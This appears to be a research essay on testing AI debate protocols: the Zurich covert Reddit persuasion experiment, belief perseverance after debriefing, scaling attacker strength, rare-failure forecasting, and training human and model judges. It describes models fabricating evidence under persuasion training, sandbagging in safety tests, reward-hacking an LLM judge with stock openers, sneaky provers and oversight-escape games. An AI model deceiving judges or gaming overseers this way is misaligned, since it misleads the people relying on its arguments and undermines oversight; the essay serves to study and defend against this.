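Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on members of r/changemyview who had not agreed to take part. Members of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, AI accounts posted 1,783 comments. The researchers measured success by counting deltas, the symbols that members award to comments that change their view.

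The accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second language model inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posting histories to help personalise the comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

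The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. In their public account, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators object that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. They also say they would have refused permission if asked. They filed a complaint and asked the university to apologise, review its procedures and oppose publication.

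The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports objections from two researchers. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the claim that the risk was low. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, said the experiment had damaged the forum because members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

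At first, the university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and said it had no power to prevent publication. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings important. After Reddit announced formal legal demands, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish, and promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. It also revealed that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

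The claim that only a covert experiment was feasible is too strong. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on downloaded posts from the same forum, without experimenting on the forum's members. Such a test can't show whether a comment changes the mind of the person who posted. But researchers could have invited members to join a study and accepted a smaller, less representative sample. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist quoted in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says researchers must inform participants about risks, even low ones.

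Judges in a consented laboratory study of debate may read arguments as misleading as those in the forum, but they have agreed to read them, know that one side may be wrong, can stop, and receive corrections. Forum members couldn't refuse, and the comments also reached bystanders reading the discussion. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, suggests that future guidelines might require consultation with communities and disclosure of AI authorship, and prohibit impersonation. These proposals matter most to testers who want to move from the laboratory to a real forum or workplace, where one person's consent doesn't cover everyone affected.

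### When a correction is not enough

Telling people that an argument was false may not remove the belief it created. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after its evidence is discredited, and the continued influence effect when people keep relying on information they know has been corrected. One explanation is that people build further ideas on what they hear. For example, a judge who accepts that `form[3]` is the phone number might then think of a good reason for a company to log phone numbers. A correction that says only that the claim was false leaves that reason in place.

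In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed that false impressions can survive debriefing. They asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were meaningless, students given high scores rated their own ability higher than students given low scores did. The difference largely disappeared when the debriefing also explained how false impressions can persist.

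More detailed corrections can work well, at least at first. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory. Afterwards, the researchers told those who had heard false arguments for it that the model had misled them, and a model rebutted each false claim in a second conversation.

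In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average. The correction then lowered it by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In a second experiment, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, ending about 3 points below its starting level.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a debriefing protects everyone. Average belief can fall below its starting level while some people still believe more than they did before. The researchers also took these ratings straight after the correction, when participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. False arguments increased trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories that the model had never mentioned, so correcting only the original claims might leave some of the effect in place.

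A third experiment shows why the debriefing should address conclusions as well as individual statements. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, 5.9% of the claims in its arguments for conspiracies were clearly false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment. Belief in the conspiracies still rose by about 4.6 points. A debriefing that only listed false statements would have corrected little in those conversations, and it would also correct little when a debater misleads a judge with carefully chosen facts.

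### Safeguards during and after the study

Choosing harmless topics limits the damage if a correction fails. Questions about invented programs are safer than questions about medicine, personal finance or current politics, though even they can teach people a mistake that they repeat elsewhere. A participant who leaves thinking that numbering starts at one may introduce a bug at work, so the debriefing should explain the general rule as well as the answer for `form[3]`. Harmless topics also make the result less general, since people may judge differently when a question affects their own lives.

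Liu, Salvi and colleagues ended their quiz experiment by telling participants whether each persuader was a human or an AI and giving the correct answers to every question except those about future events. A debate study should do the same for each case, explain the flaw in the misleading argument, and then let participants try a similar question. It should include the cases they judged correctly, because some of those verdicts were lucky, and say which arguments were true so that people don't learn to distrust those as well.

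A later check is necessary because persuasion can last. In the political studies that Vanguard reported, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. After a month, the tester should ask participants about the same claims again and put the same questions to a comparison group that never saw the false arguments. If 15% of the comparison group and 25% of the debriefed participants believe a false claim, roughly one in ten debriefed participants is still misled, and everyone who saw that argument should receive a better correction.

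The right to withdraw data can bias the result, since people who feel foolish may be more likely to use it. Suppose 600 judges give one verdict each and an attack misleads 228 of them, or 38%. If 46 of the misled judges and 19 of the others withdraw, the attack's success rate in the remaining data is 34%. The tester must respect these choices but can report how many people withdrew from each arm. In this example, the true rate must lie between 30% and 41%, depending on how the 65 missing judges voted.

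Attackers should receive only personal information that participants have provided for this purpose. For instance, they might learn how a judge answered a short programming test, but they should not search the judge's social media or infer the judge's ethnicity or politics. Because of this limit, a low success rate is little evidence of how an attacker who knows the judge well would perform. If the developer is concerned about such attackers, the tester can ask participants for consent to use additional relevant information in a separate arm of the study.

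### Releasing arguments that work

Persuasion researchers often publish all their materials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) made all its code and replication materials public, and Costello and colleagues put every conversation online, including those that promoted conspiracy theories. Publishing this material lets others check whether the attack was strong and the answer key was correct. After the Zurich experiment, the moderators left the remaining AI comments visible because members had a right to know what they had read.

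The danger from material produced in a debate test depends on how easily it can be reused. A misleading argument about one invented program is almost harmless outside the study, but a model trained to mislead people can produce new arguments on other subjects, and the human verdicts used to train it could help someone build another. Publishing the arguments can also spoil later tests, because future judges may recognise them and future models may learn from them.

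A tester can publish the design, the success rates, the ordinary arguments and a few examples of each kind of attack, and share the full set of attacks with independent researchers who agree to conditions on its use. The trained attacker needs tighter control. For example, the tester could let those researchers run it on the tester's own computers without copying it. The consent form should describe these plans, since the released material may include participants' mistakes.

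## Comparing the test attacker with stronger future ones

A judge who withstands one attacker may still fail against a better one. Developers who plan to rely on debate for years have to consider debaters that argue more skilfully than any model they can test today. Testers can learn something about how a judge would fare against such debaters by strengthening the attacker or weakening the judge in steps and measuring how the attack success rate changes. Every such comparison depends on an assumption about how future attackers will differ from present ones.

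### Plotting success against effort

The simplest step is to increase attack effort by running the same attack with 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates per argument and plotting the success rate for each. Suppose judges err on 2% of arguments. If the candidates are independent and the attacker recognises the ones that will succeed, the best-of-*n* formula gives the predictions in the middle column. The last column shows invented measurements.

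| Candidates per argument | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 8% | 3% |
| 16 | 28% | 4% |
| 64 | 73% | 4% |

The measured curve is almost flat, and there are two main explanations. Errors may not depend on the argument, because judges lapse at random or get a few questions wrong whatever anyone argues. Then an attacker that chose better among the same candidate arguments wouldn't succeed more often. Alternatively, the candidates may have included misleading arguments that the test attacker failed to recognise. A future attacker that recognised them would succeed 73% of the time.

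To tell these explanations apart, the tester has people judge all the candidates, including those the attacker rejected. With 50 questions and 64 candidates for each, there are 3,200 arguments. The tester shows each argument to one person, and about 64 lead to a wrong verdict. The tester then shows those 64 to ten new people each, which brings the total to about 3,840 verdicts.

- If the errors were random lapses, the new people will be wrong only about 2% of the time.
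- If particular arguments caused the errors, most of the new people will be wrong too, and the 64 arguments will be spread over about 36 of the 50 questions. The attacker had a winning argument for each of those questions and usually submitted something else.
- If particular questions caused the errors, most of the new people will again be wrong, but nearly all 64 arguments will belong to one or two questions.

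The share of questions with at least one argument that keeps misleading new people is also useful in itself, because it estimates how often an attacker could succeed with these candidate arguments if it always recognized the misleading ones.

A flat curve can also mean that the candidates are too similar. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the model ranked highest. This increased the persuasive effect of two open-source models by 2.3 percentage points, but of commercial models by only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that commercial models' replies may vary less, leaving less to choose from. They chose only among replies to the same prompt, and expect choosing across prompts to work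 better. A tester who gets a flat curve can try choosing across prompts before concluding that judges are hard to mislead.

### When training changes the arguments

Training is another form of effort. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, report that reinforcement learning makes even small language models significantly more persuasive. Training can also change the kind of argument a model uses, so its effect is hard to predict from a curve based on the number of candidates.

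Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The juror, another language model, began with a 10% belief that the defendant should be convicted, and the prosecutor's reward depended on how far this belief rose. Before training, the larger prosecutor raised the belief by 37 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points.

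The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence on record. Before training, they invented about one claim per trial. After training, they invented more than six, though nobody had told them to. Inventing evidence was among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate strategies, such as logical appeals.

The juror was a model and there was no defence lawyer, so these numbers don't predict how often people would be misled in a debate. An honest opponent with the same evidence could have pointed out the made-up claims. But a tester who had measured only the untrained prosecutor would have prepared judges and opponents for far fewer made-up claims.

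### Comparing successive models

A tester can also run the test with last year's model and this year's, using the same judges and questions. Extending the trend to next year's model assumes that whatever made the newer model more persuasive will keep improving at a similar rate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shows that forecasts of a stronger attacker's persuasiveness depend heavily on which measure of strength the tester uses. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasive effect, but there was no reliable relationship among models that commercial developers had trained further for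 release. A forecast based on size alone would also have missed the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. That difference is larger than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence also increased its persuasive effect, from 8.3 to 10.6 points, but made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all conditions.

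False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Checking every claim for accuracy in a debate test may therefore not remove most of a strong attacker's persuasive power.

If successive attackers all succeed at about the same rate, stronger ones may still do better. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, to measure skill at several games between an overseer and a model trying to escape oversight. They expect skill at such a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play it properly, then rise with general ability, then flatten again once further ability no longer helps. Three successive attackers that all succeed 4% of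 the time may therefore have reached the upper plateau, or they may not yet have left the lower one.

In their version of debate, all the players were language models. On questions about common misconceptions, debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability increased, which Engels and colleagues expected because debaters oppose each other. Judges' ratings rose with general ability. This is encouraging for model judges, but human judges don't improve when developers release new models. Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. At that gap, the stronger player should win ten games out of eleven. They estimated that debate would succeed 52% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate models overseeing one another, and less often at wider gaps.

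If newer attackers win more often, the reason for the increase also needs to be examined. In a game about hiding malicious code, more capable models won more often only because more of their code worked. Their working code was no better hidden than that of weaker models. A newer attacker in a debate test might likewise win more often because it follows the rules better, and gains of this kind would soon stop.

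### Expert persuaders as a yardstick

People who persuade for a living are a reference point that doesn't change with each new model. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Their 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

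During coaching, debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. None of the 318 individual effects the researchers estimated for human persuaders exceeded the models' average. A test in which skilled people fail to mislead judges is therefore weak evidence of what a model could do.

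In the last experiment, the models competed with fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues measured something closer to judge error, because their quiz questions had right answers. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 were persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and those who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time.

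| Who argued | For the right answer | For the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |

So Claude was better than people at both helping and misleading. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, deceptive arguments reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

### Why a changed opinion is not a wrong verdict

None of these studies measured how often a judge errs while an opponent answers. An average shift in opinion doesn't even show how many people change sides. A 13-point shift on a 100-point scale moves someone who starts at 45 into agreement, but someone who starts at 20 still disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who had opposed the position supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

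Donations are even less like verdicts, since a person may already believe that a charity does good work and just need a push to give. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) directly compared effects on beliefs and actions. In one experiment, conversations with AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition was unrelated to the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). Since the effect on opinions didn't predict even the effect on a closely related action, a tester can't assume that the model with the largest effect on opinions will cause the most wrong verdicts.

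The lack of an opponent in these conversations may matter even more. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' advantage mainly to how much information the models supply. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited the speed and length of their responses. In a debate between two copies of a model, the honest side can make as many claims as the dishonest side. Whether that cancels the advantage depends on how long refuting a claim takes compared with making one, and on how much the judge can absorb.

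The judge probably can't do the filtering alone. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up. It also wouldn't help that persuasion fades over time, because a debate judge gives a verdict straight away. In conversations the researchers followed up after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

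Liu, Salvi and colleagues' table also leaves the question open. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1, but no quiz taker heard both sides of the same question. Subtracting one effect from the other would assume that a rebuttal doesn't change an argument's effect.

### Weakening the judge or informing the attacker

Testers can't use an attacker that doesn't exist yet, but they can imitate its advantage by handicapping the judge, for example by allowing two minutes instead of ten or by choosing judges who have never programmed. Some evidence suggests that the judge's knowledge matters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and by 5.4 points among people who knew more.

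It is hard to say how large an improvement in the attacker a given handicap on the judge represents. Suppose an older attacker misleads 6% of judges who have ten minutes, 11% of those who have five, and 20% of those who have two and a half. A newer attacker misleads 11% of judges who have ten minutes. On these questions, the newer model's improvement had the same effect as halving the judge's time. If the next model improves by the same amount, it should mislead about 20% of judges who have ten minutes.

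This forecast assumes that time pressure and better arguments cause the same kind of error. A hurried judge may skip a line of code, but a judge who believes that numbering starts at one can read every line carefully and still be wrong about `form[3]`. If future attackers concentrate on false beliefs like this one, a test with hurried judges will give little warning. Testing with novices has a similar weakness, because it will reveal mistakes that experts have learned to avoid, while an attacker facing experts has to find mistakes that experts make.

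A tester can check the assumption by comparing the two attackers' arguments. If the newer attacker's successful arguments also mislead hurried judges more often than the older attacker's do, the handicap is at least sensitive to the right kind of attack. If the newer attacker's arguments exploit something that time pressure doesn't affect, the two sets of error rates matched by coincidence.

The tester can instead give the attacker information that it wouldn't normally have. For example, the attacker might see the honest opponent's reply to each draft before choosing which draft to submit. This imitates a debater that predicts replies perfectly, and assumes that better prediction will make future attackers dangerous. Some information helps little. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personalising the arguments, for instance by telling the model a person's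 initial opinion or demographic details, made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average.

Developers can make some handicaps permanent rules of the debate. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to short, slow messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points. A developer can impose the same limit on every future debater, but this would also restrict the honest side. A stronger model may also make better use of 50 words than the models in that experiment did.

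### Checking that the attacker is trying

An attack may also fail because the model producing it could mislead judges but doesn't. Some models refuse, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when Engels and colleagues asked it to play an AI trying to escape its monitors. Others may comply but argue badly, and a model that recognises a safety test might do so on purpose. Refusals are obvious in a transcript, but a deliberately poor argument looks like an honest attempt by a weaker model.

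One precaution is to use an attacker that hasn't been trained to refuse. Jones and colleagues generated the harmful requests for their experiments with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful.

Testers can also train the attacker on its success rate instead of relying on instructions. Before training, the larger of Wei and colleagues' two prosecutors raised the juror's belief by 37 points, compared with 49 for the smaller one. After training, both raised it by 86. Nothing suggests that the larger model had been holding back, but a tester who only gave it instructions would have underestimated it by more than half. Training can also miss what a model is capable of, because it can't reinforce strong deceptive arguments if the model never produces any.

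The tester can also have the same model argue the honest side. Suppose a new model is far better than its predecessor at defending true answers, and at other tasks that require planning and explanation, but no better at defending false ones. False answers may be hard to defend against a good opponent, or the model may be underperforming when it defends them. To find out which, the tester can give the model a strong misleading argument written by someone else and ask it to improve the wording. If the model makes the argument worse, its low success rate with false answers isn't good evidence about the judge.

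### Forecasting rare failures

Because small tests can miss rare failures, Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast them in language models:

1. For each query in a test, estimate the probability *p* that it produces the harmful output, even if that probability is tiny.
2. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each into a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
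4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That is impressive for very small probabilities, but if a protocol tolerates a 10% error rate, a forecast that is too low by a factor of ten could make a useless protocol look safe.

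For human judges, *p* would be the share of people an argument misleads. Suppose one argument in 100 misleads at least 5% of people, and one in 1,000 misleads at least 12%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 misleads at least 22%, and one in 100,000 at least 35%.

Jones and colleagues could usually calculate *p* directly from the model, but measuring these shares requires human verdicts, and testing 1,000 arguments on 50 people each would take 50,000 of them. Chance also inflates the highest measured shares. If every argument misled exactly 2% of people, about three of the 1,000 would still mislead at least five of their 50 judges. A tester would probably have to use a surrogate judge, and the forecast would then describe the surrogate rather than people.

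The line also describes only the kinds of argument in the sample. Suppose one argument in 20,000 quietly changes the meaning of a term and misleads 90% of people. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *n* new cases exceeds a given level of risk as 1 − *F*ⁿ, where *F* is the share of cases at or below that level, here 0.99995. The chance of finding such an argument is about 5% in a sample of 1,000 and more than 99% in a sample of 100,000. The tester would most likely see a smooth line and forecast 35% instead of the true 90%.

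This happens in practice. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven language models and real user messages marked as toxic. From a sample of messages, they forecast the highest probability in a larger set that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen for its large error, it was almost two orders of magnitude too low, even though the larger set was only about eight times the size of the sample. They conclude that no forecasting method can succeed if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Their remedy is to retrain the model until its rare failures become predictable, which a tester can't do with people.

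Jones and colleagues assume that the test and later use draw queries from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts the queries to the model. Their method can therefore estimate what happens when the same attacker makes more attempts. But a stronger attacker might use the one-in-20,000 argument every time, however rare it was in the test sample.

Testers can watch for this by sorting successful arguments into types, at each level of effort and for each new model. Suppose the success rate rises from 4% to 6% between two models. If the increase comes from the same types of argument, extending the trend is at least reasonable. If it comes from a new type, the earlier measurements don't show how much that type could raise the success rate, and testers have to build a new attack around it.

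## Training judges to resist misleading arguments

If a test refutes a theorem's assumption about judges, a developer can look for a protocol that assumes less, or try to bring the assumption closer to true by choosing better judges and training them. Training helps if judges get better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. But it may just make them more skeptical in general, so that they reject more true claims as well as more false ones.

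### Discernment and suspicion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that true claims seem more convincing to the judge on average than false ones, but that some false claims seem more convincing than some true ones. The judge accepts any claim that seems convincing enough to pass a cut-off, and a more suspicious judge has a higher cut-off. Discernment, written *d*′, is the difference between how convincing true and false claims seem on average, measured in standard deviations.

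The table assumes that both ranges follow a normal distribution with the same spread. It measures the cut-off from the average false claim.

| Judge | *d*′ | Cut-off | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | 1.25 | 11% | 40% |
| Very suspicious | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4% | 60% |
| More discerning | 2.5 | 1.25 | 11% | 11% |

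A test that used only false claims would give the more suspicious judge and the more discerning judge the same score. But an honest debater whose case depends on a true claim loses 40% of the time before the more suspicious judge. She loses more often than she wins before the very suspicious judge, which violates completeness.

A judge who is suspicious of Alice's claims will also side more readily with Bob's objections, so a dishonest Bob can win by objecting to true claims. And when most claims are true, added suspicion makes the judge reject many more true claims than false ones. If 10 claims in 1,000 are false, raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 1.25 catches about one more false claim and rejects about 173 more true ones.

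A tester can measure discernment without assuming normal distributions by asking judges to rate each claim instead of accepting or rejecting it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. In the table, the AUC is 86% for the first three judges and 96% for the last.

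### What inoculation changes

Most research on preparing people for misleading messages is about news. *A signal detection approach to understanding the identification of fake news* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, 2022) introduced signal detection theory to this field, and its use has since caused a dispute about a popular kind of training.

Inoculation theory, which William McGuire proposed in 1961, holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument should help people resist the full-strength version, much as a vaccine protects against disease. Its best-known modern application is Bad News, a browser game in which players win followers by spreading misinformation and learn six manipulation techniques, such as discrediting opponents and impersonating people through fake accounts. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes similar training for users of AI, arguing that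 people need to experience an AI system's failures as well as read about them.

Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, randomly assigned people to play the game Bad News or an unrelated game. Playing Bad News lowered people's reliability ratings of misleading posts by 0.60 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for research on persuasion. But this result doesn't show whether players had become more discerning or just more suspicious in general.

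Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, therefore reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using ratings of true items as well as false ones. They concluded that when the true and false items were comparable, the games made people rate all news as less reliable but didn't improve discernment, the ability to tell true from false. In Basol and colleagues' data, players' discernment rose by a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, while their caution rose by 0.47.

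The reanalysis also changes what the evidence on duration means. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues (2021), players still rated false headlines as less reliable after 13 weeks, but they had taken several tests in between. In another, with no tests in between, the effect had disappeared after nine weeks. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players' discernment hadn't changed at any point in either experiment, so only their extra caution lasted in the first and faded in the second. Other training fades too. According to *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a brief inoculation message still helped people recognise misinformation after seven days, but the benefit of a five-day game didn't last until the follow-up.

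New experiments have mostly supported the critics. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report that four student teams repeated the 2020 experiment with more true posts. In all four, the game reduced belief in true posts as much or almost as much as belief in false ones. One large Indian study, by Iyengar and colleagues (2023), had found a clear gain in discernment, but all its participants saw headline set A before the game and set B after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discernment didn't improve, even among those who saw the sets in the original order, so the order alone doesn't explain the earlier gain.

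Practice with feedback is an alternative, because it can teach people to recognise true items as well as false ones. Leder and colleagues (2024) added feedback exercises to the game Bad News. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had people practise on true and fake news with feedback. Discernment did not differ significantly between this group, a group that played Bad News and a group with no training.

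The next table compares people before and after training, using effect sizes that Seabrooke and colleagues collected or measured. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Study and training | Participants | Discernment | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues, game | 198 | +0.09 | +0.47* |
| Maertens and colleagues, game and repeated tests | 118 | +0.12 | +1.40* |
| Maertens and colleagues, game only | 110 | +0.20 | +0.87* |
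| Iyengar and colleagues, game | 1,002 | +0.45* | +0.15* |
| Seabrooke and colleagues, game | 150 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Leder and colleagues, game only | 2,558 in both groups | −0.05 | +0.35* |
| Leder and colleagues, game and feedback | (same study) | +0.06* | +0.16* |

Feedback roughly halved the increase in caution, but the gain in discernment was tiny.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with larger datasets. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), found that inoculation lowered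 the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20, whereas general suspicion would have lowered both.

Seabrooke and colleagues reply that the review by Lu and colleagues covered many kinds of training besides games, and that in the studies both sides analysed, inoculation mostly lowered trust in real news. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that Simchon and colleagues used only experiments run by proponents of inoculation. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise, combining 33 of them wouldn't remove it. The new analysis still moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works.

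Both sides agree that training should improve discernment, but they disagree about whether these games do. Nobody rewrote the headlines to mislead people who had already played the game, so the trials leave out the hardest part of the problem for debate.

The techniques may also be poor guides to who is lying. Seabrooke and colleagues note that reputable newspapers use polarising language too. In a debate, the honest side may also sound confident or quote an expert, so a judge who learns to distrust these signs will reject sound arguments. No list of manipulation techniques covers mistakes such as misreading `form[3]` as the third field.

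### Teaching people how AI persuades

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested training aimed at persuasive AI. In their tutorial, people play a language model going through the stages of its training and learn how a model comes to produce biased or persuasive text. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Then 274 participants met an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel.

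The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be.

Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. That pattern looks more like suspicion than discernment, but Fan and colleagues cite the amounts people paid as evidence of discernment. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so the tutorial may have changed who paid as well as how much. Whether to give to charity also has no right answer, so the experiment can't measure judges' error rates.

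### Selection, practice and written rules for debate judges

A developer can also select judges with a qualifying test, as Barnes and Christiano did for the physics debates. The test should contain as many true claims as false ones. It should also be long, because among 100 judges who are each right 80% of the time, about seven will score at least 19 out of 20 by luck and return to 80% afterwards. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that selection also does little to reduce errors on questions that mislead nearly everyone.

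When judges practise, debaters should defend true and false claims in the same style, or the judges will learn to recognise the style. For example, a judge could read two equally confident arguments about sign-up code, one that `form[3]` is the phone number and one that `form[4]` is the city, decide whether each claim is true, and then see the program run.

Written judging rules can have a similar effect. The rule "Before reading the arguments, write down the number of each field, starting from zero" improves discernment because it corrects the judge's reading of both safe and leaky lines. The rule "When in doubt, assume a leak" only moves the judge's cut-off for calling a line leaky.

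But a rule can also create a new error. In some programming languages, such as Lua and R, numbering starts at one. A judge who has learned always to start from zero will misread programs in those languages, and an attacker who knows about the training will choose such programs. The rule should therefore tell judges to first check which language the program is written in.

### Adversarial training of model judges

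In adversarial training, developers retrain a model judge on the arguments that misled it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a simple example. During one training run, a model stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", because its judge, another language model, rewarded them. The researchers cut model-written solutions down to their opening lines and labelled these fragments as wrong. Judges trained on the fragments became much harder to fool with such openers.

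Other weaknesses are harder to remove without making the judge too suspicious. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports that the same input changed about 10% more of a model's medical decisions when it came from a senior clinician than from a medical student. A plausible clinician's opinion, even one the researchers had fabricated, could draw a model away from a correct decision. Training a model to ignore clinicians would stop this, but the model would also ignore clinicians who were right.

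An early and detailed study of repeated adversarial training is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. Each round had four steps:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones to the same problem.
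2. They froze the verifier and trained the prover, which they told to be either helpful or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing incorrect ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, keeping older ones and balancing correct with incorrect.
4. They went back to the original versions of both models and began the next round with the enlarged mixture of data.

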